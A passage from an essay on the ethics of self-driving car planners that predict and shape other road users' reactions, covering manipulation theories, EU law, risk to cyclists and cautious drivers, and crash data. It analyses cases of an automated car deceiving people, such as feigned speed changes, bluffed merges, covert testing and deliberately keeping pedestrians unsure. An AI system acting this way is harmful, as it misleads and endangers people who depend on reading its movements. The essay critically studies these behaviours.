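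Engineers could also replay the merge with a response model in which the driver never reacts. If the car now waits, its original merge relied on her reaction. The test would work even for a system with no separate response model, if engineers could simulate both drivers who react and drivers who don't.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour or beliefs. Researchers can measure it indirectly by testing how well she understands the system, for example by seeing whether she can predict what it will do, because someone who understands a car's driving well is harder to influence without her knowledge. Asking her whether she is aware of the influence is less reliable, since she may be wrong about how the system works and the question itself may prompt her to say yes.

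To measure harm, researchers compare what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise. The choice of this baseline matters as much here as it did for the courtesy term.

An influence-aware planner has an incentive and an intent to affect people in almost everything it does around them. Some researchers would call all intentional influence manipulative. Carroll and colleagues object that this definition would include software that orders maths exercises to help students learn. It would also include a car that slows down early so that a pedestrian feels safe to cross. Covertness and harm therefore distinguish one manoeuvre from another.

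### An open cut-in is closer to coercion

Rational persuasion means offering people reasons they can weigh for themselves, and coercion means leaving them only one acceptable option. Susser and colleagues point out that both are usually out in the open, although persuasion is nearly always acceptable and coercion rarely is. For Carroll and colleagues, someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't.

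An indicator light signals to the driver behind that the car is going to change lanes and leaves her free to make room or not, though a false signal can be used to trick her. Cutting in changes what she can safely do. Before the cut-in, she could safely stay at 100 km/h. Afterwards, there is a car 20 metres in front of her, and she knows exactly why she is braking. The car has coerced her if the lane beside her is full, but has only put pressure on her if that lane is clear, because she could then reasonably move into it instead.

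The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case that might still count as manipulation. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to be suicidal in front of a police officer, who takes him to hospital. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules require her to admit him at the officer's request. The man tricks the officer, but he gets his way with the psychiatrist by arranging her situation. The driver who brakes for a cut-in is in the psychiatrist's position. Some writers also call arranging someone's situation manipulation, while Claudia Mills reserves the word for influence on how people see their options.

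Coercion is no less serious a charge than trickery, but it requires different evidence. An investigator would need to know what else the hatchback driver could safely have done to establish coercion, and what she believed and whether the car's movements misled her to establish trickery.

Coercion isn't always wrong, either. The philosopher Allen Wood argues for defining words like "coercion" without building a moral judgement into them. Under such a definition, a car that holds its speed past a side road coerces the driver waiting there, but its right of way justifies this, a justification the car on the slip road lacks.

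### Five manoeuvres

The table applies the accounts to five manoeuvres by an influence-aware planner. It leaves out incentive and intent, which are present in all five.

| Manoeuvre | Bypasses reason? | Hidden influence? | Trickery? | Pressure? | Covertness and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging in turn | No | No | No | Very little | Both low |
| Forcing a merge into a small gap | Only if she reacts before she can think | No | Only if the car is bluffing | Yes, up to coercion | Low covertness, possibly serious harm |
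| Edging over to test a driver | No | If she can't tell that it is a test | Only if the car doesn't want the gap | Some | Some covertness, usually little harm |
| Feigning a change of speed | No, but it misdirects her reasoning | Yes | Yes | Little | High covertness, harm depends on timing |
| Keeping people unsure | No, but it obstructs their reasoning | Yes, unless people are told | If the car would in fact always avoid them | Yes | High covertness, harm from delay and strain |

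Merging in turn is not manipulation on any of the accounts. Suppose two lanes become one at roadworks and drivers are taking turns. The self-driving car indicates and moves across when its turn comes, and the driver behind eases off the accelerator. She correctly believes that the car is merging and is entitled to. She also has a real choice, because the car would have to wait if she refused to let it in.

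The forced merge is coercion if the driver has no safe alternative to braking, and pressure if she has one. It usually involves no deception. But a car with quick reflexes may be able to avoid a collision by swerving back into its own lane if she doesn't yield. She might then brake only because she wrongly believes the car will otherwise hit her. If the planner relies on her not knowing that the car would swerve back, the merge is a bluff, and the car both coerces and deceives her, like a robber with a toy gun.

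Edging towards a lane to see how a driver responds is harder to judge. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023), in *SHAPE*, distinguish between hiding the intent to influence someone and hiding the means. The driver can see the car edging over, so the means are open, but she may not realise that it is testing her response. Whether this matters depends on how the car uses that response. In the earlier example with two types of driver, the car was trying to enter the gap and did so once she made room. Its movement was an ordinary signal to be let in, like the ones human drivers give.

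The verdict changes if the car doesn't need the gap and edges over only to learn how timid the driver is, perhaps for a later encounter. This is hidden trickery, because she makes room for a merge that was never going to happen. It fits Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation most closely if the planner has learned that certain drivers flinch and nudges them for that reason. Simply making room for a car that is drifting towards you is sensible and doesn't show a weakness in how you make decisions.

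For the feigned speed change, suppose a driver is waiting to turn across the car's path. The car accelerates for a second to make her think it will arrive sooner, though it already plans to slow down again. She waits, although she had time to turn. She has naturally drawn a false conclusion from a real acceleration. Carroll and colleagues give a comparable verbal example, in which someone keeps you off a plane by telling you about real, recent crashes.

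This is manipulation on the trickery account and the hidden-influence account, and on Renzo's version of bypassing reason, since the car uses her sensible inference to mislead her. It can be manipulation even if she ignores it and turns anyway. The reverse feint, in which a car brakes to invite a driver across while planning to speed up again, is more dangerous because the car could hit her.

A car can make the same movements without deceiving anyone. It might slow down for a pedestrian who seems about to step out, then speed up again when he stays on the kerb. To tell the two cases apart, engineers could look at the plan the car had when it began to brake. The braking was deceptive if the plan already included speeding up again and the car had no reason to brake other than the driver's reaction. Engineers could check for other reasons by rerunning the planner with a driver who ignores the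 braking and seeing whether the car still brakes.

The last manoeuvre comes from the proposal by Sagheb and colleagues to reward a robot for keeping people unsure whether it will avoid them. This need not give anyone a false belief. If the car sometimes backs off early and sometimes presses on, a person who is unsure what it will do has judged it correctly. But if the car would always avoid her, and moves so that she can't find this out, it is tricking her.

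Renzo's account applies even without trickery. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross needs to know whether the car will stop, and the planner is rewarded for keeping her from knowing. This is the only one of the five manoeuvres whose objective includes keeping someone ignorant. The influence is also hidden, since she is unlikely to guess that the hesitant, changeable driving has a purpose.

A company could remove the secrecy by announcing that its cars vary their behaviour on purpose. The tactic might still work, because people still wouldn't know what the next car was going to do, but it would then be an open threat, which fits the pressure account better. Random ticket checks also keep passengers guessing. They seem fair because they only threaten people who haven't paid, whereas an unpredictable car threatens everyone in its path, including people who have the right of way.

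### A planner has no intentions

One objection is that a planner only minimises a cost function and doesn't intend anything, so it can't manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several possible replies, including that manipulation might not require intention, or that machines might manipulate only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk holds that manipulators influence people without caring whether their method reveals any reason to do what the manipulator wants. A planner that chooses between an honest signal and a feint purely by how well each works would fit that description.

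Marcia Baron argues that even for humans, manipulation requires only that they aim to get their way and are reckless about how they do it. Her standard would also cover a company team that rewards its cars for short journeys and never checks whether they feint. Carroll and colleagues insist that describing a system as having intent doesn't absolve its designers, and Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues report that most machine ethicists and policymakers also place moral responsibility on people.

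Feints could appear even when no planner predicts their effect on other drivers. Suppose a company tries 50 variations of its driving software and keeps the one with the shortest journeys. If one variation happens to brake and accelerate in a way that makes other drivers hesitate, the company may end up keeping it for that reason, though neither the engineers nor the software planned to mislead anybody. Carroll and colleagues describe the same danger in recommendation software, where repeated retraining and tuning can favour manipulative strategies. A car company would therefore have to examine how the chosen version drives as well as what its planner predicts.

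The objection does succeed for accidental effects. If a reactive planner brakes for a carrier bag and a waiting driver takes this as an invitation to turn, the car has misled her but hasn't manipulated her, because it would have braked for the bag even with no other drivers around.

### Braking is a reflex

Another objection is that drivers who brake for a cut-in are reacting rather than deciding, so there is no decision for the car to manipulate.

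This is partly a question of fact. In the simulator experiments, some people sped up instead of braking, and others yielded less as they got to know the car, which a fixed reflex wouldn't produce. But these people had some warning. A driver who suddenly finds a car just in front of her may well brake before she has thought about it.

If the driver brakes because she is startled, the accounts disagree about whether the car manipulates her. For Susser and colleagues, manipulation influences decisions, so a startle response falls outside their definition. On the strict view that manipulation bypasses reason, it would be one of the few everyday examples that fit perfectly. The best comparison may be a shove, which moves people without changing their minds. The objection might then clear the car of manipulation, but only by replacing that charge with one of something like force.

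According to a related but opposing argument, influence-aware planning is wholly manipulative because it treats people as mechanisms. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen thinks that calling something manipulation always involves the metaphor of operating a person like a machine. The planner's mathematics seems to make this metaphor literal, since it represents the driver as d(u), a function whose input is the car's own plan.

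But the planner uses the same function when it stays behind a distracted driver or leaves a nervous one more room. Any prediction of how a person will react, including a parent's guess about what will upset a child, treats the reaction as something with causes. The feint is objectionable because it changes the driver's response by giving her misleading evidence about what the car will do.

### Human drivers do the same

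Human drivers edge forward, bluff and cut in, and supporters of influence-aware planning add that any car inevitably affects the people around it. Noggle answers a similar argument about "nudges", small changes to how a choice is presented. In his example, a man is going to a job interview in an underground carriage so packed that passengers can't help bumping into one another. Under cover of this, he bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse the bump he chose. Likewise, the fact that a car can't avoid influencing people doesn't excuse faking a change of speed, which it can avoid.

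The comparison with human drivers does support the milder manoeuvres. Edging towards a lane works as a request because drivers already understand it as one, so an automated car that does it in the usual way hides very little. If the car edged over in an unfamiliar way, or at moments when no human would, other drivers would no longer know what it meant. On Cohen's view, one thing that makes an influence more manipulative is how far it departs from what people expect in the situation.

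Human habit doesn't excuse feints in the same way. Feints are acceptable in football because both sides have agreed to a game that allows trickery, but drivers have made no such agreement and depend on being able to read one another's movements. A driver who brakes to lure someone out and then accelerates is behaving badly, whether that driver is a person or a computer.

Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right, and that calling it manipulation adds nothing. This is persuasive for the forced merge, where the danger and the disregard for priority are enough to make the manoeuvre wrong. It is less persuasive for a feint that delays a driver by four seconds on an empty road, unless she has a right not to be misled by other people's driving. Perhaps she does, but that right would protect her from much the same thing that other philosophers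 call manipulation.

### Whether the EU's ban reaches driving

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The techniques must have the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The same conditions apply to a second ban, on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the goal as preserving people's ability to make autonomous decisions.

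Neither ban mentions words or screens, so a movement could in principle be a deceptive technique. The difficulty is that the Act largely leaves vehicles to other laws, in three steps:

1. The EU AI Act's *Annex I* lists product laws that interact with the Act. Section B of the list includes the regulation under which the EU approves motor vehicles for general safety.
2. Article 6(1) classifies AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the listed laws and the product needs an outside assessment.
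3. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 2*, only a few named provisions apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. Article 5 isn't one of them.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the list of provisions in July 2026, but neither the old list nor the new one includes Article 5. The amendment also redefined a safety component as a part that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The recitals exclude software that only serves convenience or optimises performance. A regulator might cite this exclusion to argue that a module for estimating driver types exists only to save time, so Article 5 applies to it. But a wrong estimate could cause a crash, so the module would still meet the definition.

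On the plain wording, then, the ban doesn't cover a self-driving car's planner. The best counterargument is that the European Commission describes the banned practices as violating fundamental rights by their very nature, so it would be strange to permit them in cars. But this argument is hard to reconcile with a provision under which "only" the listed articles apply. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union would make the final decision.

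If the ban did apply, it would prohibit few of the five manoeuvres. Neither merging in turn nor openly forcing a merge uses a deceptive technique, even if the forced merge is dangerous. A feint is deceptive, but one that delays someone by a few seconds does no significant harm. The ban could cover a feint that lured a driver into the car's path. It could also cover motion designed to keep people unsure, if that motion was likely to cause serious accidents.

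Whether edging over to test a driver counts as "subliminal" would depend on how the term is defined. Franklin and colleagues favour a broad definition that includes cases where people see the stimulus but don't realise that it is an attempt to influence them, or how it works. That definition would cover a driver who saw the car edge over but didn't know it was testing her. The ban would still require significant harm.

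The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The version the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, quoted by Franklin and colleagues, also mentioned known or predicted personality traits, which would effectively have included an estimate of how timid a driver is. The final ban does not cover a planner that targets cautious people in general, but it might cover one that took advantage of older drivers' slower reactions if Article 5 applied to vehicles.

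The Act leaves other product-safety law in place, so the EU could still forbid deceptive driving through its vehicle-approval rules. A rule could prohibit a car from starting a change of speed or direction that it already plans to reverse, unless it would have made the same movement with nobody there to react. This wouldn't require a definition of manipulation.

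## Who carries the collision risk

A rule against deceptive movements would leave honest merges alone, and an honest merge can still injure someone. For each person affected by a manoeuvre, the imposed risk is

chance that the other road user fails to react in time × chance that a crash follows × harm the crash does to that person

Suppose a fleet of automated cars makes 10,000 merges that rely on the driver behind to make room, and in 100 of them (1%) the driver doesn't. The car usually swerves back in time, but one in 50 of these failures ends in a crash, so the fleet has two crashes. The planner's estimate of the probability of yielding, 0.99, was correct and well above the 0.92 threshold in the merge example.

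Even two crashes matter when one driver can meet the same fleet many times. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that human drivers had about four police-reported crashes per million miles on non-motorway roads in four American urban areas. At that rate, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year has a crash about every 25 years. If the fleet merges in front of her twice a week, she has an extra crash about every 50 years, which raises her risk by half.

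### The same merge in front of a cyclist

The two people in a collision face the same chance of crashing, but they rarely face the same harm. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner designed to distribute risk fairly. It estimates harm largely from how much a crash would change each road user's velocity:

A's change in velocity = B's mass / (A's mass + B's mass) × the speed of A relative to B

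If the merge happens on a city street and ends in a collision at a relative speed of 20 km/h, two 1,800 kg cars would each change velocity by 10 km/h. If the road user behind is a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle, her velocity changes by about 19 km/h and the car's by about 1 km/h. She also has no seat belt, airbag or metal shell. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore convert the change in velocity into a probability of serious injury using separate curves for protected and unprotected road users, fitted to American crash records.

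If the cyclist makes room 99% of the time, as the driver did, the planner's estimate of success stays the same and the fleet still has two crashes in 10,000 merges, but the cyclist now suffers almost all of the harm.

A planner that ignores other people's injuries could even become more likely to go first. In the merge example, a failed merge carried a penalty of 50 for the car. If the penalty to the car and its passengers for failing in front of a cyclist is only 10, the threshold for going first drops from 0.92 to 0.60. The cyclist also has a stronger reason to yield, which makes the planner favor the merge even more.

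### Harm behind the driver who yields

The planner counts the other 9,900 merges as successes, but people can get hurt in those too. Suppose the driver has to brake hard in one of every ten, someone is following her too closely in a fifth of those cases, and one in 50 of these followers runs into her. That makes about four crashes, twice as many as the failed merges caused. These are no-contact crashes, which the automated car helps cause without touching anyone. Drivers who swerve instead of braking can sideswipe a car in the next lane, and a cyclist who swerves can hit the kerb.

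Lost time is a much smaller harm. Slowing down for the slip-road merge delays the hatchback driver by about 1.3 seconds. Over 10,000 merges, these delays add up to about three and a half hours, but each is so short that hardly any driver would notice it.

Stress is harder to dismiss, because drivers in the virtual-reality merging trials felt safe less often around the automated car. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an automated car that passes through a slower vehicle's blind spot and then cuts in front. The manoeuvre may be objectively safe, but the people in the slower vehicle can still feel in serious danger.

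### Measuring induced braking

Crashes are too rare to show quickly whether a new version of the software presses other drivers harder to yield. In the illustration, 100 failures to yield produce two crashes and 98 near misses. An update that doubled the failures would produce four crashes, an increase that could easily be chance. It would also produce 196 near misses, and an increase that large would almost certainly not be chance.

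Induced braking is even more common, and automated cars already track the speed of the vehicles around them. But it is hard to work out what a driver would have done if the automated car had stayed in its lane. A company could estimate this by matching her with drivers who were in the same lane, at the same speed and in similar traffic when nobody merged. If those drivers slowed by 6 km/h on average and drivers behind the merging car slowed by 20, the merge caused about 14 km/h of the slowdown. Comparing only her own speed before and after the merge isn't enough, because she may have slowed for a queue.

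The company could make the same calculation for human drivers merging at the same place. If their merges also cause a loss of 13, the automated car's merges are ordinary.

An average loss of speed can hide the dangerous cases. A driver who loses 20 km/h over four seconds brakes at 1.4 metres per second squared, which the driver behind her can easily match. If she loses it in one second, she brakes at 5.6. The company should therefore count hard braking separately and record how close the vehicle behind was. It also needs to separate the merges where the car had priority from the rest. For cyclists and pedestrians, the equivalents of induced braking include swerving, stopping and stepping back onto the kerb.

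### Fairness in everyday driving

The philosopher Himmelreich argued in 2018 that the really hard ethical questions about self-driving cars come from mundane situations, such as how cars should behave at crosswalks. Because the answers affect everyone in a city, Himmelreich thinks the city or society has to agree on them. Much of the debate has instead concerned the trolley problem, which asks whom a car should hit if it can't avoid a crash. Himmelreich argued that such extreme situations are a distraction, and says in the Justice Everywhere interview *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars* that philosophers took up the trolley problem partly because the public discussion had.

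This argument applies well to merging. Someone decides how heavily the planner penalizes a failed merge and whether that penalty includes a cyclist's injuries, without choosing a particular victim. Those decisions apply to every merge the fleet makes, and at present a few engineers can make them privately.

Geisslinger and colleagues' planner makes such a decision explicit. Like other planners, it compares many possible paths and follows the one with the best total score, but it calculates a separate risk for each road user on every path. It sets aside any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless there is no alternative. For example, the car stays behind a cyclist if overtaking is too dangerous. The planner then scores the remaining paths for risk, comfort and lost time.

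The risk score combines four ethical principles:

J_risk = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

J_B is the average risk to everyone involved, and J_E is the average difference between one person's risk and another's. J_M reflects the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. J_R makes a person's risk count for less if they are responsible for the danger, for instance because they are breaking a traffic rule. The weights, w, set how much each principle counts.

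Suppose that pulling in ahead of a cyclist gives the car's passengers a risk of 1 unit and the cyclist a risk of 9. Waiting gives the passengers a risk of 6, because someone may run into the back of the car, and the cyclist a risk of 5. A selfish planner pulls in. So does a planner that only minimises average risk, since the average is 5 for pulling in and 5.5 for waiting. If the difference between the two people counts as much as the average, pulling in scores 5 + 8 = 13 and waiting scores 5.5 + 1 = 6.5, so the car waits. (The worst possible harm is about the same either way, and nobody is breaking a rule.)

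Giving the equality principle this much weight can make the planner rank a path above pulling in even though it endangers the passengers and helps nobody. Another path that leaves the cyclist's risk at 9 and raises the passengers' risk to 9 would score 9 + 0 = 9, which the planner ranks as better than pulling in. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. The problem also arises in larger groups, because adding one unit to the safest person's risk in a group of n raises the average by 1/n but reduces the average difference by 2/n. The designers can avoid it by giving equality less than half the weight of average risk. With a weight of 0.4, the car in the example still waits for the cyclist, but it no longer ranks the equal-risk path above pulling in.

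Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight when they tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The car's own risk was similar to that under a selfish planner, while the risks to others, especially vulnerable road users, were significantly lower. Levelling down therefore doesn't seem to have been a large problem. Vulnerable road users still carried more risk than the car, because they suffer more in a collision. In the simulated accidents themselves, third parties suffered similar harm under both planners, but there were few accidents to compare.

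The simulated road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car. The results therefore show how a planner can distribute the risk of collisions with people who don't react, but not how much it would make people brake. The lack of reactions is also why Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility discount out of the test. In the slip-road merge, the discount wouldn't justify imposing more risk on the hatchback driver anyway, because she is travelling lawfully in her own lane.

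Tolksdorf and colleagues object that this planner accounts for the car's uncertainty about the cyclist but not for the cyclist's uncertainty about the car, which may be in her blind spot. They built a planner that can minimise the car's estimate of its own risk, its estimate of the others' risk, or the average of the two. In 683 simulated scenarios, minimising the average instead of only the car's own risk raised the car's risk by 7.5–8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4–22.3%. Minimising only the others' risk produced the highest total risk, because it put so much on the car.

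In one of Tolksdorf and colleagues' merges, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its path well, and dropped back to a larger gap when they couldn't. This suggests that a fair planner can be assertive, as long as people can see what it is about to do. It also counts against keeping people unsure on purpose, because that raises the risk from their point of view. But the researchers set the drivers' uncertainty by hand, and these road users didn't react to the car either.

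### Whether averages are enough

In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020), a group of experts advising the European Commission, set a stricter standard of fairness. They recommend that no category of road user should face more risk of harm from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. Lower average risk or other benefits, such as less congestion, wouldn't justify added risk to one category. The recommendation applies separately to each new model and software update, so a company couldn't use the good record of earlier versions to offset an update that made its cars pushier.

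The experts go further for vulnerable road users, proposing to compare each group's share of the harm with its share of the time people spend on the road. If cyclists die disproportionately often, regulators could require manufacturers to show how their cars reduce the risk to cyclists, perhaps by slowing down near them or giving them more space. The experts would allow this to leave drivers less space, as long as the total harm to drivers doesn't rise. The aim is for cars to adapt to vulnerable people, who have so far had to adapt to cars. A planner that merges more readily in front of a cyclist because it predicts she will yield works against this aim.

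These recommendations aren't law, and they have two gaps when applied to pushy merging. They address physical harm and leave psychological harm for later work. Their example categories of road users are pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and vehicle passengers, so a car that shifted risk from bold drivers to cautious ones could go unnoticed. The experts do ask for continuous monitoring of near-collisions and sudden braking, and regulators could extend that monitoring to cases where a car makes other drivers brake.

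### What the crash records show

Defenders of automated cars can answer much of this with crash statistics. If the cars injure far fewer people, complaints about who bears the remaining risk may seem petty.

There is strong evidence that self-driving cars crash less than human drivers, at least for Waymo, the only large operator that publishes its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues, who work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same areas. They read the reports of Waymo's crashes and counted only those that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers.

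| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate relative to human drivers (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.23 (0.12–0.45) |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
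| Involving a motorcyclist | 1 | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) |

The sideswipe figure is the most relevant to merging, because a failed lane change often ends in a sideswipe. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), which covers driverless cars from all American operators, found that in sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the driverless car was stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles. A car that had just forced its way into a gap would normally be moving. Jang also found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones, though this finding weakened in some checks.

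Rear-end crashes are less reassuring. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers, but were hit from behind only 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance. Sudden braking by the driverless cars could explain the smaller reduction, but Jang finds no sign of it in how the cars were moving at impact. Driverless cars were stopped in 52% of rear-end crashes and human-driven ones in 65%.

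The cyclist figure probably overstates the risk. It comes from three crashes, and companies have to report even trivial contact with a cyclist, which people often don't report to the police. By contrast, in more recent data covering 270 million miles up to June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, with reductions of 93% for crashes involving pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. The latest peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. According to Jang, it found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

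Waymo's totals also limit how often its cars can be making merges like the ones in the illustration. The company estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 185 injury crashes. At one such merge every ten miles, they would have had about 5,400 crashes over 270 million miles. Some of those would have injured nobody, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that Waymo's cars make such merges much less often or complete them much more safely.

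Empty cars make injuries harder to compare. Nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang estimates that the empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human crashes. Having fewer people at risk is a real benefit, but it doesn't protect the driver of the other car. The figures for pedestrians and cyclists are less affected, because the person who gets hurt is usually outside the car.

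These records cover only some of the risk that a pushy car could impose. Teoh and colleagues had no driverless motorway miles to study, so their results don't apply to high-speed merges. The federal order behind the data required companies to report crashes their vehicles contributed to, even without contact. But companies can report only the crashes they learn about, and a driver who is hit from behind may never connect the crash with the robotaxi that pulled in a few seconds earlier. The records also leave out near misses and cases where a robotaxi makes another driver brake. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the current system is inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion.

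### Fewer injuries and a larger share

Total injuries can fall while injuries to some people rise. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 people a year, of whom 20 are cautious drivers. Automated cars reduce the total to 40, but 25 of those are cautious drivers. Cautious drivers are now worse off, which would break the European experts' rule if they counted as a category. If 15 of the 40 were cautious drivers instead, their share of injuries would still rise from 20% to 37.5%, but fewer of them would be hurt, which is easier to defend. Crash reports don't record how cautious a driver was, so nobody could detect either outcome from the published statistics.

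The best reply is that cautious people may gain the most from safer traffic. They cause fewer crashes, so a larger share of their risk comes from other people. Suppose 100 cautious drivers have four crashes, three of them caused by others, while 100 bold drivers have eight, also with three caused by others. If automated cars replace enough bad drivers to halve the crashes caused by others, the cautious drivers' total falls by 38%, to 2.5, and the bold drivers' by only 19%, to 6.5. Even if pushy merging then adds half a crash to the cautious drivers' total, they still have 25% fewer crashes than before. The same reasoning applies to pedestrians and cyclists, who can do little to protect themselves from a speeding or drunk driver, and Waymo's figures are consistent with it.

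This is a good reason for cautious people to want automated cars on the road, but not for the cars to push in front of them. The improvement comes mostly from eliminating speeding, drunk driving and phone use, which automated cars could still do while waiting for bigger gaps. The fair comparison is therefore between pushier and gentler settings of the same car. With the gentler setting, the cautious drivers in the example have 2.5 crashes instead of 3.

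A company could still defend the pushier setting if a gentler car would be so slow that its passengers went back to driving themselves. Cautious drivers would then avoid half a crash but again face the 1.5 crashes they had been spared. To make this argument honestly, the company would have to show how much time its cars lose by waiting for bigger gaps, and how many riders would leave as a result.

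## Where assertive driving becomes exploitation

A cautious driver could be safer than before and still object that a pushy car takes advantage of her. In the last example, the cautious drivers had four crashes without automated cars, three with the pushier setting and 2.5 with the gentler one. The pushier setting still makes these drivers safer than they were, but by choosing it the company denies them part of the possible safety gain to save its passengers time.

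### Taking unfair advantage

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, revised 2022) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, or using their vulnerability for one's own benefit. Benefiting from a weakness isn't enough, since a chess player who attacks a weak defence does nothing wrong. The victim also doesn't have to end up worse off than before. A hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water is better off than if the seller had walked past, but worse off than if the seller had charged a fair price.

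A critic who claims that a car exploits cautious drivers therefore has to show that caution is a vulnerability, that the car gains from it, and that the gain is unfair. The gain is easy to show. In the earlier example with two types of driver, the car gained 3.5 on average by merging ahead of a cautious driver and would have lost 6 by merging ahead of a bold one.

Caution is not obviously a vulnerability, because it mostly keeps people out of crashes. Robert Goodin describes exploitation as "playing for advantage in situations where it is inappropriate to do so", in breach of a duty to protect the vulnerable, however they became vulnerable. That duty clearly covers an older driver who leaves long gaps because she reacts slowly, and a cyclist who yields because a crash would hurt her far more than the car's passengers. It may not cover an alert thirty-year-old who likes a lot of room and could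 choose to stop yielding. But a planner often can't distinguish him from the older driver, since both leave the same gap, so a company that takes Goodin's duty seriously would have to treat both as vulnerable.

Alan Wertheimer's account of exploitation focuses on the terms of the deal. A fair price is what something would fetch in a competitive market where neither side takes special advantage of the other's poor judgement or difficult situation. John Locke had a similar idea in 1661: if anchors usually sell for 100 pounds, it is unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000. In traffic, the rough equivalent of a market price is the room that drivers usually leave when they pull in ahead of one another. A car that pulls in 40 metres ahead of most drivers but 20 metres ahead of timid ones gives the timid ones worse terms. On this view, the car can exploit cautious drivers even if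 their caution isn't a weakness in any deep sense, as long as it leads the car to leave them less room.

Engineers could use recordings of human driving to estimate how much courtesy drivers normally show each other. Sun and colleagues used 100 lane changes on a Californian motorway to estimate how much weight people give to courtesy, then checked the result on 53 more. They warn, however, that we may not want a car to imitate human drivers, even if we can model them well. In a city where everyone cuts in, a car that imitated other drivers would cut in too.

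Nicholas Vrousalis describes exploitation as domination for gain, in which one party gets another to do something because of its power over them, and benefits. His account doesn't require unfairness. A forced merge fits it well, since the driver brakes because a car is in her way, and the car saves time. It fits just as well if she is bold, so caution hardly matters. The problem is that the account also covers a car holding its speed past a side road. A driver waiting to pull out stays put partly because the car could hit him, and the car benefits by not having to slow. Richard Arneson raises a similar objection about people who profit from others' needs on fair terms. Someone who sells a sandwich to a hungry customer at a normal price profits from the hunger, but it is hard to see what he has done wrong.

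Another part of Vrousalis's account is more useful for driving cases. On this account, domination involves acting on a justification that one would have reason to be ashamed of stating openly. A company could happily tell the driver who waited that its car went first because it was the car's turn, but it would be less happy to tell her that the car went first because she looked nervous.

Benjamin Ferguson adds the condition that an exploiter who gains unfairly must also believe that the gain wrongs the other person, or be negligent in failing to believe it. A planner has no beliefs about wrongs, but the company's managers can. If they see in the company's records that the drivers their software classes as cautious do nearly all the braking, and they release the next version unchanged, they probably meet this condition. Managers who never checked the records might meet it through negligence.

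Some philosophers use "exploitation" without passing judgement. In *Exploitation*, Wood (1995) describes exploiting a person as making use of her by taking advantage of a vulnerability, which is typically degrading but not unjust by definition. In this sense, a car that merges because a driver is timid exploits her even if the merge is safe, but it does not necessarily wrong her.

The non-worseness claim gives companies little defence against the charge that they exploit cautious drivers. It holds that if someone has a right not to deal with another person, dealing with them can't be morally worse than staying away, provided that both benefit, both consent and nobody else suffers. A company might argue that because it didn't have to put cars on the road at all, cautious drivers can't complain about a service that leaves them better off. But most theorists of exploitation doubt the claim.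 Even if it is true, the drivers never consented and, unlike shoppers offered a bad price, they can't refuse to share the motorway with a robotaxi.

### Every verdict needs a baseline

John Roemer's test for exploitation asks whether a group would be better off, and everyone else worse off, if the group withdrew from society. If so, the group may be exploited, though Roemer adds further conditions, including that the others dominate it. Cautious drivers who withdrew to a city without automated cars would go from three crashes back to four, so the test does not count them as exploited. Comparing their situation with the gentler setting instead gives the opposite answer. Roemer's theory was about classes and property, but the same difficulty of choosing a comparison arises at a single junction.

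Sun and colleagues' courtesy term makes the comparison explicit:

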